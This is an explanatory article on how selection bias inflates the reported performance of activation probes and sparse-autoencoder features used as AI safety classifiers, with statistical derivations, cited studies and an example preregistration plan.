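# Choosing Features and Probes for AI Safety Classifiers Without Overstating Their Performance

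## Safety classifiers, probes and the data that test them

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole conversation for misuse or dangerous content. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers alongside the main model to detect requests that should not get an ordinary answer, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The classifier may be a second language model or a much smaller model that uses numbers the main model has already computed.

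A team building the smaller kind of classifier typically has a few hundred prompts, labelled harmful or harmless, and thousands of measurements it could use to classify them. It tries many of these measurements and keeps whatever scores best. If the team reports that score as an estimate of how well the classifier will work, the estimate tends to be too high, because the same data were used to choose the winner and to score it. This excess is the selection bias, and its size depends on how widely the team searched and how it divided its data.

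### What happens when a classifier fires

A classifier gives each input a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags every input that scores above a threshold set by the team. What happens to a flagged input depends on policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the policy for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. When the biology classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, which responds instead.

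The classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless request, such as a patient's question about a lab result, and a false negative when it lets a harmful request through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would produce many false positives, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules that define the classifier's scope and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

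Such classifiers are in everyday use. Google DeepMind has put probes that detect cyber misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists real-time classifier guards among the protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity.

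The same disclosure describes two cases in which researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins and the classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from acquiring known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these projects involved novel compounds. The two cases count as misses only under a broader definition of harmful. Any error rate therefore depends on the definition someone chose when labeling the data.

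### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. The models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) have between 3,584 and 5,120 activations per token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations.

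Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the main model already computes to answer the user. A monitor built this way adds only the probe's own arithmetic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe to pick out conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

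The simplest kind is the linear probe:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, learned in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products to get $w \cdot x$, and then adds a constant offset $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts this total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures only how far a prompt's activations lie along it. Two prompts whose activations differ only at right angles to $w$ therefore get the same score.

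Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). This means $w$ has between eight and eleven weights for each of the 450 labelled prompts. With more weights than prompts, a linear probe can nearly always separate its training prompts without error, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore little evidence that the probe works. To limit this overfitting, developers usually add a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero during training.

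Classifiers can also use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and most features are inactive on any given token. A feature often responds to something a person can name, so a developer may prefer a classifier built from five features to one built from 4,096 weights with no clear meaning.

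### How the candidate pool grows

The candidate pool is all the features, layers, architectures, seeds and settings from which the final classifier could come. Few teams write it down. It grows through ordinary engineering choices, each with a modest number of options. The counts below are invented but not unusual.

| Choice | What the team decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Which layer supplies the activations | 32 |
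| Token position | The last 8 tokens, the last 32, or the whole prompt | 3 |
| Pooling over tokens | Average, maximum, or highest average in a moving window | 3 |
| Architecture | Linear probe, or a neural network with one or two hidden layers | 3 |
| Penalty strength | How hard training shrinks the weights | 5 |
| Random seed | The random numbers from which training starts | 10 |
| Alarm threshold | The score above which the classifier flags an input | 20 |
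| SAE feature | Which features to use, if the team builds on an SAE | 16,384 per layer |

Leaving aside SAE features and the choice of threshold, these options give 32 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 43,200 possible probes. Trying twenty thresholds for each makes 864,000 classifiers, and the team has 450 prompts to compare them. The classifiers are less varied than this count suggests, because neighbouring layers carry much the same information and a penalised linear probe trained to convergence ends up with the same weights whatever the seed. However, the count leaves out probes that combine several layers, as some in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) do by joining them end to end, and 32 layers make 496 possible pairs.

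An SAE dictionary of 16,384 features at each of 32 layers gives a team 524,288 single features to try. There are about $10^{19}$ possible sets of five features from one layer, too many for any computer to test. A procedure that searches for the best five is still selecting from all of those sets, even though it tests only a tiny fraction of them.

A developer can deliberately keep the pool of candidate probes small. Tsatsos used a single architecture, averaged the activations over the last 8 tokens, left the penalty at the software's default value and searched only over layers.

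### Training, validation and test sets

The standard way to avoid overestimating a probe's performance is to split the data into three sets. A probe learns its weights from the training set. The team uses the validation set to choose among trained probes, and the test set only to score the one it chose. With 450 prompts, a team might train on 270, compare probes on another 90 and score the chosen probe on the remaining 90.

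Those last 90 prompts are a small test set. If 40 are harmful and 50 benign, misclassifying one harmful prompt changes the detection rate by 2.5 percentage points. Small teams therefore often use cross-validation, which tests on every prompt while still keeping it out of the training data for that test. The team splits the data into, say, eight parts, trains on seven, scores on the eighth, repeats this for each part, and averages the eight scores.

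Plain cross-validation gives a fair score for a procedure that the team settled beforehand. If the team runs it for each of 43,200 probes and reports the best average, it has used the same data to choose the probe and to score it. In nested cross-validation, the team makes every choice in an inner loop, then uses an outer loop to score the whole procedure, including those choices, on data the inner loop never used. Tsatsos did this for the choice of layer. He grouped each type of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts that share its alarming words, held out each of the eight groups in turn, and picked the layer by holding out each of the other seven in turn. Depending on which group was held out, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B. Several layers were presumably about equally good, and there was too little data to tell which was best.

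Averages over folds also look more certain than they are. Any two of the eight rounds share six of their seven training groups, so their results are correlated. Tsatsos warns that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, by an amount nobody can estimate from one dataset.

### AUC, error rates and distribution shift

The AUC is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one. Suppose a probe scores the two harmful prompts in a test set at 0.9 and 0.4, and the three benign prompts at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt at 0.9 scores higher than all three benign prompts, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in five of the six harmful–benign pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

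The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed classifier needs one. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the probe flags one of the two harmful prompts, a true positive rate of 50%, and one of the three benign ones, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm and leaves the true positive rate at 50%. Lowering it to 0.35 catches both harmful prompts but brings back the false alarm. The AUC is 0.83 in all three cases. Two classifiers with the same AUC can therefore behave quite differently at the threshold their operators use.

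Each of these figures also depends on the data that produced it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it receives in use, as when a team trains on single English questions but its users send long conversations in Portuguese. Tsatsos tested a milder shift by running the probes trained on XSTest on 2,474 prompts from other public collections. On XSTest, the probes had beaten a classifier that uses only the text of the prompt by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On the new prompts, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a group of prompts that sound harmful but are benign. He concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

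A random split of XSTest could not have revealed this, because both halves would have come from the same source. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing imitates the shift. A team with five sources of prompts trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each source has been the test set once.

### Three ways to choose

There are three competing views on how a team should go from a large pool of candidates to one classifier without overstating its performance. A team could combine parts of all three by writing down its pool in advance, fitting everything in it under a penalty, and scoring the result once on fresh data. The views differ on which danger is most important to avoid.

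One option is prespecification, in which the team writes down its choices and its analysis before it sees the outcome data. Otherwise, an analyst who can still change the layer, the pooling or the metric after seeing results will drift towards a combination that makes performance look good, quite possibly in good faith, and will be unable to say afterwards how many alternatives there were.

Penalised selection fits all the candidates together, with a penalty on the size or number of their coefficients. Its supporters prefer this to selecting a few candidates outright because a choice between near-equals might well have been reversed by another sample of prompts, and because it discards any useful information in the rejected candidates.

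The remaining view is that a team should search widely and test once. Its supporters worry that a narrower search would miss a much better classifier, so they let the team try anything on the training and validation data. But they insist that the team leave the test set untouched until its choice is final. If the team changes something after seeing the test score, the test set becomes another validation set.

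## Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

Suppose a team scores $m$ candidate probes on the same labelled prompts. The score of candidate $i$ has two parts:

$$\text{score}_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the candidate's true performance, the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ comes from the particular prompts the team collected. If the team had chosen one candidate beforehand, the noise would be zero on average and the score would be a fair estimate. But the team keeps whichever candidate scores highest. Candidates with lucky noise are more likely to come first, so on average the winner's noise is positive and its score is too high.

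### How fast the excess grows

The excess is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good and their noise terms are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The winner's score is then too high by the largest of $m$ random draws. The chance that a single draw exceeds $t$ standard deviations is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$, so on average no more than $m\,e^{-t^2/2}$ candidates exceed it. That number falls to one at $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}$, which is roughly where the largest draw lies:

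$$E[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \approx s\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

The same expression is a strict upper limit, by an argument that does not need independence. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda E[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; E\left[e^{\lambda \max_i \varepsilon_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_i E\left[e^{\lambda \varepsilon_i}\right] \;=\; m\,e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $E[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \le (\ln m)/\lambda + \lambda s^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln m}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2\ln m}$.

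The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates because of the logarithm. Squaring that number raises the limit by about 40%. But the excess is proportional to the noise, so halving it requires halving the noise, which takes about four times as many prompts.

### Useless probes, good probes and mixed pools

A useless probe gives scores that have nothing to do with the labels. Every ordering of the prompts is then equally likely, and the standard error of the AUC follows from counting the orderings:

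$$s = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of harmful examples and $n_0$ the number of benign ones. With 50 of each, $s = \sqrt{101/30{,}000} = 0.058$, so a single useless probe usually scores between 0.44 and 0.56. The table gives the expected score of the best of several independent useless probes on those 100 prompts. The limit and the expected maximum are in units of $s$.

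| Candidates | Limit $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ | Expected maximum | Expected best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| 480 | 3.51 | 3.02 | 0.68 |
| 43,200 | 4.62 | 4.20 | 0.74 |
| 131,072 | 4.85 | 4.44 | 0.76 |

The pool of 43,200 candidates was counted earlier from ordinary engineering choices, and the pool of 131,072 consists of SAE features, with 16,384 at each of eight layers. Going from 480 candidates to 131,072 adds only 0.08 to the best score. With ten times as many prompts, 500 of each kind, the expected best score among 480 useless probes would be about 0.56 instead of 0.68.

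These figures are somewhat too high for SAE features. When a feature is inactive on nearly every prompt, both prompts in most harmful–benign pairs score zero. Ties count as half, so the feature's AUC stays close to 0.5, and chance can raise it only a little.

A developer is more likely to be choosing among probes that all work. Suppose 20 independent probes each have a true AUC of 0.90, again tested on 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts. Noise is smaller near the top of the scale, and the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.032. The best of the 20 is then expected to score about 0.90 + 1.87 × 0.032 = 0.96. The team would report that its probe puts 4% of harmful–benign pairs in the wrong order, when the true figure is 10%. (The AUC cannot exceed 1, which squeezes the upper end of the distribution, so the exact figure is a little below 0.96.)

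In both examples all the candidates are equally good, so the winner's lead is entirely noise. Real candidates differ in quality. If their true AUCs are also roughly normal, with standard deviation $\tau$, then noise accounts for a share $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average candidate, and the rest is real. For example, if the true AUCs of 20 probes average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.044, about the size of the noise at that level, the top-scoring probe will score near 0.92 and have a true AUC of about 0.86. The search was worth doing because it found a probe about 0.06 better than average, but the measured gain of about 0.12 is twice the real one.

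### Correlated candidates and combined features

Candidates in a real pool are rarely independent. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to misjudge the same prompts, so a lucky set of prompts raises all their scores together. This shared luck doesn't affect which candidate scores highest, so it doesn't add to the bias. If the noise in any two candidates' scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.32, and the expected score of the best of 480 useless probes drops from 0.68 to about 0.56. The shared luck still makes the winner's score uncertain, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

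Combining selected features works in the opposite direction. Suppose a team has 480 useless features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and tests them on 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts. The difference between a feature's average on the harmful prompts and on the benign ones is only noise, with standard deviation $\sqrt{1/50+1/50} = 0.2$. The team keeps the ten features with the largest differences in favour of the harmful prompts. These differences average about 2.4 × 0.2 = 0.48.

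The team then adds the ten features together. The ten lucky differences add up to 4.8, while the ordinary variation between prompts grows only to $\sqrt{10} = 3.2$. Harmful prompts now score about 1.5 standard deviations higher than benign ones, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.86. By the same calculation, the single best of the 480 features would have an AUC of about 0.67, and ten features picked in the same way from 131,072 would have an AUC of 0.96. On new prompts, all three would have an AUC of 0.5.

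Cross-validating the sum afterwards does not help. The sum has no weights to train, so every round tests the same classifier on prompts already used to choose its ten features, and the result is again 0.86.

### A pool of 480 probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a pool of this size in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* to find out whether activations in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, distinguish test prompts from real users' requests. At each of the model's 80 layers, they built one probe from each of six sets of contrasting examples, for a total of 480.

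For each of the six sets, they kept the layer with the highest AUC on a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset whose prompts are labeled "testing" or "deployment". They used the same data to set the alarm threshold at the point where the true positive rate most exceeds the false positive rate. They then applied the six selected probes to prompts from three academic benchmarks, two collections of instructions and user queries, and a portion of the Situational Awareness Dataset itself. After comparing the results, they chose one of the six for their remaining experiments.

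The AUC used to choose each layer has some selection bias because it is the best of 80. The later comparison used mostly other sources, so it was a fairer check on the choice of layer, although it then helped to choose among the six winners. The size of the bias from the first step depends on the number of prompts and the correlation between layers. The appendix lists 400 prompts for the Situational Awareness Dataset. On a balanced set of that size, the best of 480 independent, useless probes would have an AUC of about 0.59 on average. All six of Nguyen and colleagues' winners scored higher, so luck alone does not explain their results. Because neighbouring layers are so similar, the bias in each winner's score is probably small.

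### Selecting features on all the data

Cancer researchers faced a worse version of this problem when microarrays let them measure the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples. Several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to distinguish tumour from normal tissue, or one type of leukaemia from another, with few or no errors.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, traced much of this accuracy to the order of the steps. Researchers had picked the genes using all the samples before testing the classifier, by cross-validation or on random splits of the same samples. The samples held out in each round were not used to train the classifier's weights, but they had already been used to choose its genes. Ambroise and McLachlan call this internal cross-validation. In external cross-validation,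 the analyst repeats the gene selection in every round, using only that round's training samples.

The comparison of internal and external error used 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes each and 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes each. In one experiment, a linear classifier was built up gene by gene, guided by its leave-one-out error, which comes from holding out one sample at a time. With three genes, this internal error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data, while external cross-validation gave errors of about 15% and 5%.

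In another experiment they split the colon samples into halves 50 times. Each time, they selected genes and trained a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin) on one half and tested it on the other. The lowest average test error, across all the numbers of genes they kept, was 17.5%, with 26 genes.

They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so that no gene could carry information about them, and repeated the gene selection on 20 shuffled datasets. Internal cross-validation still gave an average error close to zero with 128 selected genes, and about 10% with eight. External cross-validation gave 40% to 45%, which is about right for a useless classifier, since guessing at random in the true proportions of 40 tumours to 22 normal samples would be wrong 46% of the time.

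A probe team makes the equivalent mistake if it ranks thousands of SAE features on all 450 prompts, keeps the best ten, and then cross-validates a classifier built on those ten. A more thorough search increases the overestimate. *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection* measured the gap between internal and external cross-validation on six microarray datasets. The gap averaged 3 percentage points when genes were ranked one at a time, and 8 points when a genetic algorithm searched for good combinations.

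The number of examples matters too. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, generated datasets of pure noise with 50 features and between 20 and 1,000 examples. They chose features and settings on all the data and then ran tenfold cross-validation. The true accuracy was 50%, but the apparent accuracy was well above that in small samples and still above it with 1,000 examples. For ten features chosen from 50 useless ones, the arithmetic for summed features gives an expected apparent accuracy of roughly 90% with 20 examples, 70% with 100 and 57% with 1,000. When Vabalas and colleagues kept the sample at 100 and raised the number of noise features from 20 to 200, the apparent accuracy also rose.

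They also tried data with a real signal, in which ten of the 50 features differed slightly between the classes. Accuracy on held-out examples improved with more data and levelled off at about 77%. When they selected features using all the data, the apparent accuracy was higher at every dataset size, and below 60 examples it often reached 100%. A team that judged by these scores could conclude that its smallest dataset had produced its best classifier.

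Published results show a similar pattern. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. Larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Faulty validation would produce this pattern, but so would leaving small studies with poor results unpublished, and the survey provides no way to separate the two.

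Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2018) made the largest comparison on real data in *On feature selection protocols for very low-sample-size data*. They used 24 datasets, three feature selection methods and five types of classifier. From each dataset they drew ten training examples per class and kept the rest to measure the true accuracy. They then estimated that accuracy by leave-one-out cross-validation, once with features selected beforehand on all the training examples and once with selection repeated inside each round.

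On one dataset with two classes and 19,993 features, selecting features beforehand gave an average accuracy estimate of 86.8% for classifiers whose true accuracy was 54.0%. Repeating the selection inside each round gave 60.3%. Across all the datasets, selecting inside the rounds gave estimates significantly closer to the true accuracy for every selection method.

With one of the selection methods, the fault hardly mattered on three datasets with 11, 20 and 26 classes, where estimates were within about two points of the truth even when selection came first. Repeating the selection inside each round gave slightly less accurate estimates on those three, because they were too low. With ten examples per class, these datasets had between 110 and 260 training examples, while a two-class dataset had only 20. The larger training sets probably explain most of the difference, though recognising one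 class among 20 is also a different task from separating two.

Researchers continued to make this mistake after the warnings. Kuncheva and Rodríguez picked 17 recent papers on feature selection without looking for ones that made it. Six had selected features using all the data, seven had used only the training data, and four did not give enough detail to tell.

### Tuning on the scored folds

A team that selects features separately within each round of cross-validation can still overstate its result if it tries five penalty strengths and reports the best average score. The team doesn't use the held-out examples to select features or fit weights, but it does use them to choose which of the five averages to report. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem.

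*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* ranks this fault as less severe than selecting features on all the data, and Vabalas and colleagues found the same when they tested the two faults separately on noise data. When only feature selection used all the data, the apparent accuracy was significantly above 50% at every sample size for both classifiers. When only tuning did, it was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes for a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and at 2% for logistic regression, which is the same kind of model as a linear probe. Changing the penalty on a logistic regression tends to produce nearly the same classifier, so the candidates are highly correlated and picking the best one gains little from luck. A more flexible classifier changes more with its settings, and its apparent accuracy rose as the grid of settings grew.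 Vabalas and colleagues caution that tuning could matter more in a project that relies less on feature selection.

The ranking also depends on how many options the team compares. In Reunanen (2004), *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size*, the search algorithm uses cross-validation scores to choose features. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever remaining feature gives the best score, until it has used all 40. This takes 820 comparisons, all scored on the same 1,000 examples.

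The best set had 12 features and an estimated accuracy of over 79%, compared with about 74% for all 40 features. But on 4,000 examples not used in the search, the 12 features did 2.4 points worse than the full set. The bias had reversed the comparison because the 12 features were selected for their high score on the search examples, while the full set was not selected by score. When Reunanen repeated the experiment with smaller samples, the apparent gain grew to 22 points with a sixteenth of the data, but the actual change stayed within about three points of zero at every sample size.

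### Reporting only the best of several finished methods

The last fault can occur even when every analysis is correct. For example, a team might run a linear probe, a small neural network and a classifier built on SAE features, each with flawless nested cross-validation, and publish only the best result. Each estimate is fair on its own, but selecting the highest tends to overstate performance. Yousefi, Hua and Dougherty (2011) named this problem in *Multiple-rule bias in the comparison of classification rules*, where a classification rule is a complete method for turning data into a classifier.

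Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured how large this bias can be. They took ten common classification methods in 124 variants and applied them to the colon data and to 102 samples from a prostate cancer study. To see what luck alone could achieve, they shuffled the labels 20 times and recorded the lowest cross-validated error among the 124 variants each time. The median of these lowest errors was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data. The median over all variants was 43% and 52%. (Calling every colon sample a tumour would be wrong 35% of the time, so 31% is less impressive than it sounds, though still better than any useless classifier deserves.)

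Choosing among the ten methods caused a large part of this bias, even when each method had fixed or properly tuned settings. Optimising the settings as well added only a moderate amount. This fits the expectation that correlated candidates add less bias, since two settings of one method usually produce more similar classifiers than two different methods do.

More data did not visibly improve the best result either. Boulesteix and Strobl went back to the true labels and drew random subsets containing 60% to 95% of the samples. The lowest error on the colon data stayed at 12% to 13% at every subset size. Individual classifiers do worse with fewer samples, but their error estimates also become noisier, so the lowest estimate can fall further below the true error by chance. The two effects roughly cancelled on these data.

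They propose reporting the lowest error alongside the median lowest error from shuffled labels, for example as a reduction "from 31% to 11%" for the colon data. A probe team could do the same by shuffling its labels and rerunning the whole search. This accounts for correlations in the pool, so the team doesn't have to guess how many independent candidates 43,200 probes amount to. But shuffling shows how much chance inflates the best score when every candidate is useless. The noise for probes with a true AUC near 0.90 is only a little over half as large as for useless ones, so subtracting the full shuffled-label inflation from the winner's score would usually correct too much.

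## The case for fixing the choice in advance

A team that settles on one probe before scoring any candidates has no selection bias, however large the pool, because its choice cannot depend on the noise in their scores. In the earlier example of 20 probes with a true AUC of 0.90, the top scorer reached about 0.96, while a probe chosen by drawing lots would score 0.90 on average. (The team must still score the probe on prompts it did not use to train the weights.)

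Statisticians who build clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of disease or death, often have few patients and many possible predictors. In his course notes, *Regression Modeling Strategies*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell advises analysts to decide how many degrees of freedom (coefficients to estimate) their data can support and where to use them, and then to use them "with no regrets". He refers readers to Ewout Steyerberg's textbook *Clinical Prediction Models* (2019) for this strategy. An analyst who follows the advice keeps a predictor even if it looks weak in the data, because dropping it would be a choice based on the data. Harrell calls options that an analyst examined but left out of the count "phantom degrees of freedom".

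### Choices that nobody reports

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much a few unreported choices can raise the rate of false positives. They simulated psychology experiments with no real effect, so a standard test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The simulated researcher could then choose between two outcome measures, add ten participants per group if the first test was not significant, control for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Each option alone raised the false-positive rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%.

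They also took such liberties in a real experiment and "found" that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.04).

In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn mostly recommended disclosure. Researchers would have to list every measure and condition, but the only thing they would have to decide in advance was when to stop collecting data. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), the three described themselves as strong believers in preregistration, which means filing a time-stamped plan of the measures and analyses before collecting any data. One of their reasons is that readers can check the plan. Without one, readers have to trust a team that says it had always intended to make an odd exclusion.

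Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that a team can have the same problem even if it runs only one analysis. They write the result of an analysis as $T(y;\phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for all the choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons. An analyst can fix $\phi$ beforehand and report $T(y;\phi)$, or compute $T(y;\phi_j)$ for many values of $j$ and report the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead report $T(y;\phi(y))$, a single analysis whose details they settled after looking at the data, and which would have been different had the data been different.

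Their examples include two papers on the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. The first paper described its window as standard practice in the field. Both papers reported significant results.

A probe team can easily do the same. Suppose it trains a single probe, notices that the probe misses long prompts, and switches from average to maximum pooling. Then it sees a poor score on one dataset, reads some of the prompts, decides the labels are unreliable, and drops the dataset. Both decisions are defensible, but both are partly responses to noise in this sample of prompts. A different sample would have exposed different faults and led to different repairs. The team's final score is therefore too high, even though it never compared thousands of probes.

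### Fixing a candidate or fixing a rule

A team can fix a single candidate in advance, such as a linear probe on layer 20 with average pooling. Alternatively, it can fix a rule for choosing one, such as training linear probes on four named layers at five named penalty strengths and keeping the probe with the highest AUC on the validation set.

If the team fixed a single candidate in advance, its score on any prompts outside the training set is fair. If the team fixed a rule for choosing among candidates, the winner's validation score is still too high, because the rule tends to pick candidates with lucky scores, just as a person would. But the team can run a written rule exactly as it stands, either once before scoring the winner on a test set or afresh in every round of nested cross-validation. Both give a fair score for the whole procedure. A search that depends on someone's judgement along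 the way is much harder to repeat in every round.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a preregistration form for machine learning that leaves room for this kind of search. Researchers complete the first half before training anything, stating the research question, the outcome, the features, how they will construct the training and test sets, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. Researchers may look at the data beforehand to find missing values or check the range of a feature, but not to see how features relate to the outcome.

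The researcher completes the second half after validation and before testing. It records the final model with its seeds and settings, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first half. The researcher doesn't have to name a model class at the start, because choosing one on the validation data leaves the test score unbiased. Hofman and colleagues note that it is sometimes better to specify how features will be selected than to specify the features themselves.

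### What the plan must settle

The definition of "harmful" is perhaps the easiest thing to adjust after seeing the results. If a probe misses requests about novel toxins, its developers can decide that novel toxins were never in scope, and the detection rate rises without any change to the probe. They can also improve the results by excluding prompts that the probe misclassified, since they can nearly always find some flaw in those prompts to justify it.

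The metric matters just as much. Hofman and colleagues describe earlier research on predicting how often people will share a post on social media. With the same dataset and model specification, accuracy was close to 100% for predicting whether a post would reach ten shares, because few posts do, but the model explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result.

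The plan needs a value or a list of options for the layer, token position, pooling, model class and penalty, which make up most of the candidate pool. The alarm threshold is better written as a rule than as a number, because a score of 0.8 may mean different things for different probes. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of each classifier they compared so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models. This kept them from picking whichever threshold gave the best detection rate. But when they averaged the scores of two classifiers, they chose the weights that minimised successful attacks on the test set. This probably did little harm for their best pair, since equal weights did nearly as well.

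Finally, the plan should state what result would count as good enough and name the subgroups the team will examine, since one of twenty subgroups will usually look remarkable by chance. A plan for a biological-misuse probe could fit on one page. The one below is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pass suspicious biology requests to a larger classifier for review |
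| Label | Harmful if a full answer would give practical help with making, enhancing or spreading a dangerous pathogen or toxin, known or novel. Two biologists label each prompt without seeing probe scores, and a third settles disagreements |
| Data sources | 2,000 harmful prompts by biosecurity testers; 2,000 benign prompts from students, clinicians and researchers |
| Exclusions | Duplicates and near-duplicates, before training starts. None afterwards |
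| Split | 60% training, 20% validation, 20% test, with all of one writer's prompts in the same set |
| Layers and tokens | Layers 8, 16, 24 and 32; all tokens of the user's message |
| Pooling | Average |
| Model class | Linear probe, one seed |
| Penalty | Five strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 |
| Selection rule | Highest validation AUC among the 20 probes. If others come within 0.005 of it, take the strongest penalty, then the earliest layer |
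| Alarm threshold | The score that flags 1% of a further 10,000 benign biology requests |
| Metric | True positive rate on the test set at that threshold; AUC as a secondary measure |
| Subgroups | English and other languages; students, clinicians and researchers |
| Good enough | The 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate lies above 80%, and the false positive rate is at most 5% for students, for clinicians and for researchers. Otherwise the team reports a failure and collects a new test set before trying again |

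With 400 harmful prompts in the test set, the probe has to catch about 336 (84%) for the whole confidence interval to be above 80%. Hofman and colleagues suggest that a team could simply commit the time-stamped forms to its code repository.

Fixing the choice in advance is harder with public datasets. Researchers who analyse existing data can't preregister before collection, so Simmons and colleagues advise them to disclose every measure and exclusion and to show that the result survives other reasonable analyses. Gelman and Loken say preregistration would be close to meaningless for data they already know well. A team that has read several papers about probes on XSTest is in a similar position, because it has a good idea which layers do well there before it writes its plan. Using new prompts for the test set would solve this problem.

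### How many candidates the data can support

In *What you see may not be what you get* (2004), Babyak explains that the number of observations limits how complex a model can be before its results become too uncertain to use. *Yoga for modeling* (2017), a post on the statistics blog Live Free or Dichotomize, gives Harrell's rule of thumb for that limit. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model should have about one predictor for every 15 events, meaning cases of the outcome of interest. A textbook page, *7.21 Generalization / overfitting*, uses this rule to calculate a sample size. If 15% of patients develop a disease and the model has five predictors, the study needs 5 × 15 / 0.15 = 500 patients.

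For a safety classifier, the events are harmful prompts. At 15 events per coefficient, the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest are enough for 13 coefficients. An ordinary linear probe with 4,096 weights would need more than 61,000 harmful prompts.

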